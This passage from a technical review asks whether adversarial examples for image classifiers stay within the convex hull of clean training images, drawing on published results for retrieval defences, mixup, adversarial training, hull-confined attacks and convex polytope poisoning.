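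An attacker can no longer feed arbitrary features to the classifier, but can still influence which neighbours the search engine finds and how much weight each one gets. Even if every neighbour belongs to the correct class, the classifier can still get their blend wrong, because class regions are convex only when the features go straight into a linear last layer, and Zhao and Cho's CIFAR-10 classifier has a nonlinear layer after the blending step. They therefore added local mixup, which trains the classifier on random blends of the neighbours' features, with labels blended in the same proportions. Under the strongest FGSM attack in their CIFAR-10 results, local mixup raised accuracy from 24.55% to 28.11% with five neighbours but made almost no difference with ten.

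The table compares an ordinary network with the version that uses ten neighbours and local mixup, at the highest strength reported for each attack. The attacks targeted the pretrained network that the search engine uses. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the top five.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 85.15% | 4.22% | 2.59% | 0.34% |
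| CIFAR-10 | With retrieval | 80.80% | 33.47% | 54.36% | 71.26% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 95.48% | 21.61% | 11.17% | 4.28% |
| SVHN | With retrieval | 92.49% | 43.49% | 65.50% | 84.10% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 88.98% | 11.65% | 1.82% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet | With retrieval | 77.68% | 14.70% | 17.67% | 35.71% |

These attacks were fairly weak. Zhao and Cho measured strength as the average squared change per value. Their highest figure for FGSM on CIFAR-10 was 0.0004, equivalent to changing every value by about 5/255. For iterative FGSM and DeepFool, the typical change was only about 2.3/255.

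The comparison also favours the network with retrieval. The attacks on the ordinary network were presumably designed against that network, since its accuracy under DeepFool is so close to zero, whereas the attacks on the network with retrieval were designed against one of its components. On SVHN, at a strength of 0.0002, replacing one FGSM step with many reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 42.09% to 11.17%, but reduced the accuracy of the network with retrieval only from 68.72% to 65.50%. The extra steps probably fitted the perturbation more closely to the component than to the whole system. DeepFool stops at the component's decision boundary, so its failure against the whole system is weak evidence of robustness.

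In a second set of tests, the attacker had access to everything except the search engine and its stored images. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, these attacks did more damage, especially one that used L-BFGS, a strong optimisation method. The network with retrieval still did better than the ordinary one under all five attacks. Neither set of tests covers an attacker who knows the stored images and optimises against the complete system. Zhao and Cho think the search engine helps partly because gradients can't pass through it, but an informed attacker could work around that.

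They attribute most of the robustness to the search. Even when an attack changed the search results, most retrieved images still belonged to the same or a similar class. The benefit may therefore come mainly from replacing the image's features with those of clean neighbours, and much less from where the attacked features were relative to the hull.

*Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also describes its defence in terms of convex hulls. One network removes noise from the image, and a second repairs the features of images that the classifier still gets wrong. The hull is defined to include both correctly and wrongly classified features, so the method makes no assumption about the hull of clean images.

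The repair network trains on blends of one correctly classified and one misclassified feature vector, each labelled with the correct class. Li and colleagues equate the set of these blends with the full hull, but the set is usually smaller. For example, if A and B are correctly classified and C is not, the hull is the whole triangle ABC, but the blends cover only the sides AC and BC. In practice, the method is closer to mixup than to projection.

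### Training on blends of clean images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced a training method that uses convex combinations directly. It picks two training images at random and blends both the images and their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The share λ comes from a beta distribution with a parameter α. With α = 1, all shares are equally likely, while smaller values of α produce more blends close to one of the originals.

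If attacked images were convex combinations of clean ones, training on blended labels should be a powerful defence. A network that had learned those labels perfectly over the whole hull would classify an attacked cat correctly as long as more than half the weight was on cats. If a test image is more than 886 units from the training hull, an 8/255 attack that stays in the hull of the training set and that image must keep more than half the weight on the original. Based on the earlier estimates of how the distances vary, probably 80% to 93% of CIFAR-10 test images are that far away. The network would resist every attack on those images, except where it misclassified the original anyway. The best model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack.

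Real mixup covers much less of the hull because it blends only two images at a time. In a Gaussian cloud like the one described earlier, all such blends would lie on edges of the hull. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also tried blending three or more images but found no further gain in preliminary experiments.

Mixup's first robustness tests used ResNet-101 networks trained on ImageNet and attacks that changed each colour value by up to 4 levels. Mixup clearly helped against one-step FGSM but hardly at all against the ten-step version. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which also blends activations in hidden layers, similarly improved accuracy under FGSM but not significantly under PGD. The paper's explanation is that mixing covers only the directions from one example towards others, while an attack can use any direction.

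More recent evidence is worse for mixup. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied it as a defence against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training images from a model. Mixup worked very well for this purpose, but the networks trained with it were less robust to AutoAttack than ordinary ones on both face datasets, with both network types and at all three budgets. The table combines results from the three papers:

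| Dataset and network | Attack | Accuracy without mixup | Accuracy with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | FGSM, one step | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | FGSM, ten steps | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | FGSM, one step | 36.3% | 71.5% |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | AutoAttack, budget 0.0005 | 84.7% | 75.6% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | AutoAttack, budget 0.0005 | 94.5% | 85.8% |
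| CelebA, ResNet-152 | AutoAttack, budget 0.0005 | 70.7% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | AutoAttack, budget 0.0005 | 84.3% | 73.7% |

A budget of 0.0005 is tiny compared with 8/255 (about 0.031). For DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub, mixup slightly raised accuracy on clean images, from 97.11% to 97.75%, but accuracy under attack fell by almost nine points, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the losses.

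Some papers on blending test only FGSM. *Region Mixup* (2024) leaves out iterative PGD on the grounds that it is so strong that any improvement would have little practical relevance. FGSM results are therefore a poor guide to whether mixup protects against attacks in general.

### What the theory of mixup guarantees

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, explain the gains against weak attacks. They show that the mixup loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus three extra terms. One of these grows with the average of

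(∇f(xᵢ) · (xⱼ − xᵢ))²

over pairs of training images, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output. This term makes the network less sensitive to fades from one image towards another.

Mixup does not train the classifier to be less sensitive to directions in which the clean images never differ. In the table-top example, every blend of clean images also lies on the table, so the blends all have the same height.

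For logistic regression, Zhang, Deng and colleagues also prove that the mixup loss is at least as large as the loss under an L2 attack of a certain radius, when both losses are approximated to second order. A low mixup loss therefore means a low loss under that attack. The radius is at most

E[1 − λ] · |cos(θ, xᵢ)| · ‖xᵢ‖

for every training image xᵢ, where θ contains the model's weights and E[1 − λ] is an average over a modified beta distribution. This average is 1/3 for α = 1 and 1/7 for α = 0.2.

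The product of the other two factors is the distance from xᵢ to the decision boundary. With α = 1, the guarantee covers attacks no larger than a third of that distance. In a linear model, such an attack can't change the class of a correctly classified training image, so the theorem limits how much the loss can rise but doesn't prevent any errors on those images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the analysis to some neural networks, but conclude only that mixup can help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step ones.

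### Mixup combined with adversarial training

The assumption concerns robust models, and a network trained with mixup alone isn't robust. Results for mixup combined with adversarial training are therefore more relevant, but the gains in those results are small or disappear under stronger attacks.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) re-examined a combined method whose developers had reported no loss of robustness under 20 steps of PGD. With a WideResNet, the combined method's accuracy fell from 45.01% under ten steps to 36.44% under 1,000. The accuracy of the paper's own method, which adapts adversarial training to each image, fell only from 48.53% to 46.54%.

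In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), adding mixup to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 improved robust accuracy by only 0.91 percentage points. The paper suggests that blended images tend to be either too far from real images or too close to the originals to be useful. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports poor results with mixup and notes that blended labels are hard to combine with adversarial training.

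Training on attacked blends seems to give more robustness than training on attacked clean images. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021) compared ordinary PGD training with a method that blends two images and then attacks the result. On CIFAR-100, the blending method raised accuracy under PGD from about 25% to 28.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.7% to 50.3%. If attacks only turned clean images into blends, the attack step should matter less, because mixup already supplies blends.

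Mixing can also happen when the network classifies an image. *Mixup Inference* (2019) blends the incoming image with other images to weaken any perturbation, and reports that this still helped against an attack designed to defeat it. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) later broke the defence with a stronger attack that did not account for the mixing.

Mixup's failure against strong attacks is evidence that those attacks use directions that blends don't cover, but it doesn't prove that the attacks leave the hull. Pairwise blends cover little of the hull's interior, and networks only partly learn the blended labels. In *Confidently Wrong*, the mixup network put 71% of its probability on the two people in a blended photo, barely more than the ordinary network's 68%, although its split between them matched the blend much better. An attack could stay inside the hull and exploit the remaining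 errors.

### Attacks that choose weights instead of pixels

An attacker confined to the hull would choose a weight for each clean image. For an attack on image xᵢ with an L∞ budget ε, the problem is to

maximise over w: L(θ, Σ wⱼxⱼ, yᵢ),

where every wⱼ is at least 0, the weights sum to 1, and no value of Σ wⱼxⱼ differs from xᵢ by more than ε. The attack starts with all the weight on xᵢ. Let g be the gradient of the loss in pixel space. Shifting a small weight c to another image xⱼ then changes the loss by about

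c · g · (xⱼ − xᵢ).

If adversarial examples stayed inside the convex hull, each would be a weighted average of clean training images, and an attacker could look for one by adjusting the weights. The allowed weights form a convex set, so a version of PGD could search them. The attacker can calculate how much extra weight on each clean image would raise the loss, shift weight to the images that raise it most, and repeat.

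Suppose an attack starts at A in the triangle with corners A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4). It can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, and the gradient of the loss is (1, −2). An ordinary attack moves to (0.1, −0.1) and raises the loss by 0.3. An attack confined to the triangle can't lower the second coordinate, so the best it can do is move to (0.1, 0), which raises the loss by 0.1.

The limits are tighter for photographs. If an attack blends in only one other image, and the two images differ by the full 255 levels at any pixel value, a budget of 8 levels per pixel value allows that other image a weight of at most 8/255, or about 3%. For two CIFAR-10 images at the average distance of 4,838, that weight moves the original about 152 units, roughly a third of the 443 available to an ordinary attack. Combining fades towards many images could use more of the budget, because their largest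 changes fall on different pixels.

Confining adversarial examples to the convex hull would also almost always rule out attacks that alter only a few pixels of a varied photograph, for the same reason that it would prevent an attack from changing the object without changing the background.

If the assumption were true for a given robust network, the strongest attack within the budget would lie inside the hull, so an attacker could search only over the weights used to combine clean images without excluding that attack. Researchers could test this by running ordinary PGD and the weight search on the same adversarially trained network. If PGD reached a higher loss, that would count against the assumption, unless the weight search had missed a better solution. Defenders would also benefit, because a certification method would have to check only the part of the budget inside the hull, which for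 a small batch has far fewer dimensions than pixel space.

*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) describes an attack that is confined to a convex hull, but one of paint colours rather than training images. The attack aims to make a detector report clouds in cloud-free scenes. Its pattern has to be painted on a real surface, so each colour must be a mixture of measured paints. Without this constraint, the optimised pattern reduced the detector's accuracy to 4% on the training scenes and 3% on the test scenes, but its colours were hard to produce with real paint. The paper describes a trade-off between how strong the attack is and how easily someone could carry it out.

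The "mixup attack" in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sounds like a confined attack but isn't one. It blends an image with a perturbed copy of itself:

x′ = λx + (1 − λ)(x + δ) = x + (1 − λ)δ.

Blending an adversarial example with its own clean original gives the same image with a smaller perturbation. No other clean image contributes to the blend, so it need not lie in the convex hull of the clean set.

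### Poisoning attacks that build a hull around a clean image

Convex polytope poisoning, developed by Zhu and colleagues, reverses the roles of clean and attacked images. The attacker leaves the target image unchanged and adds slightly altered, correctly labelled images to the training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, five altered ships were meant to make a network classify a particular frog as a ship. The attack adjusts the ships until the frog's features lie in or near the convex hull of the ships' features.

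Their proposition relies on class regions being convex. If the frog's features are in the convex hull of the five ships' features, any linear last layer that classifies all five ships as ships must also classify the frog as a ship. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) notes that the guarantee depends on assumptions such as a linear classifier.

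Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% with 1% of the training data poisoned, when the victim retrained just the last layer. When the victim retrained the whole network, surrounding the target in the last hidden layer almost never worked. Building hulls around the target in several layers raised the success rate above 60% for network types the attacker had used to prepare the poisons, but the attack still rarely worked on a very different type.

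The attack has to create the hull membership that Wang and colleagues assume. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a feature space that usually has hundreds, so an unrelated image would almost never lie in their hull by chance. Even after optimisation, the target may only be near the hull, but the attack can still succeed if no decision boundary runs between them.
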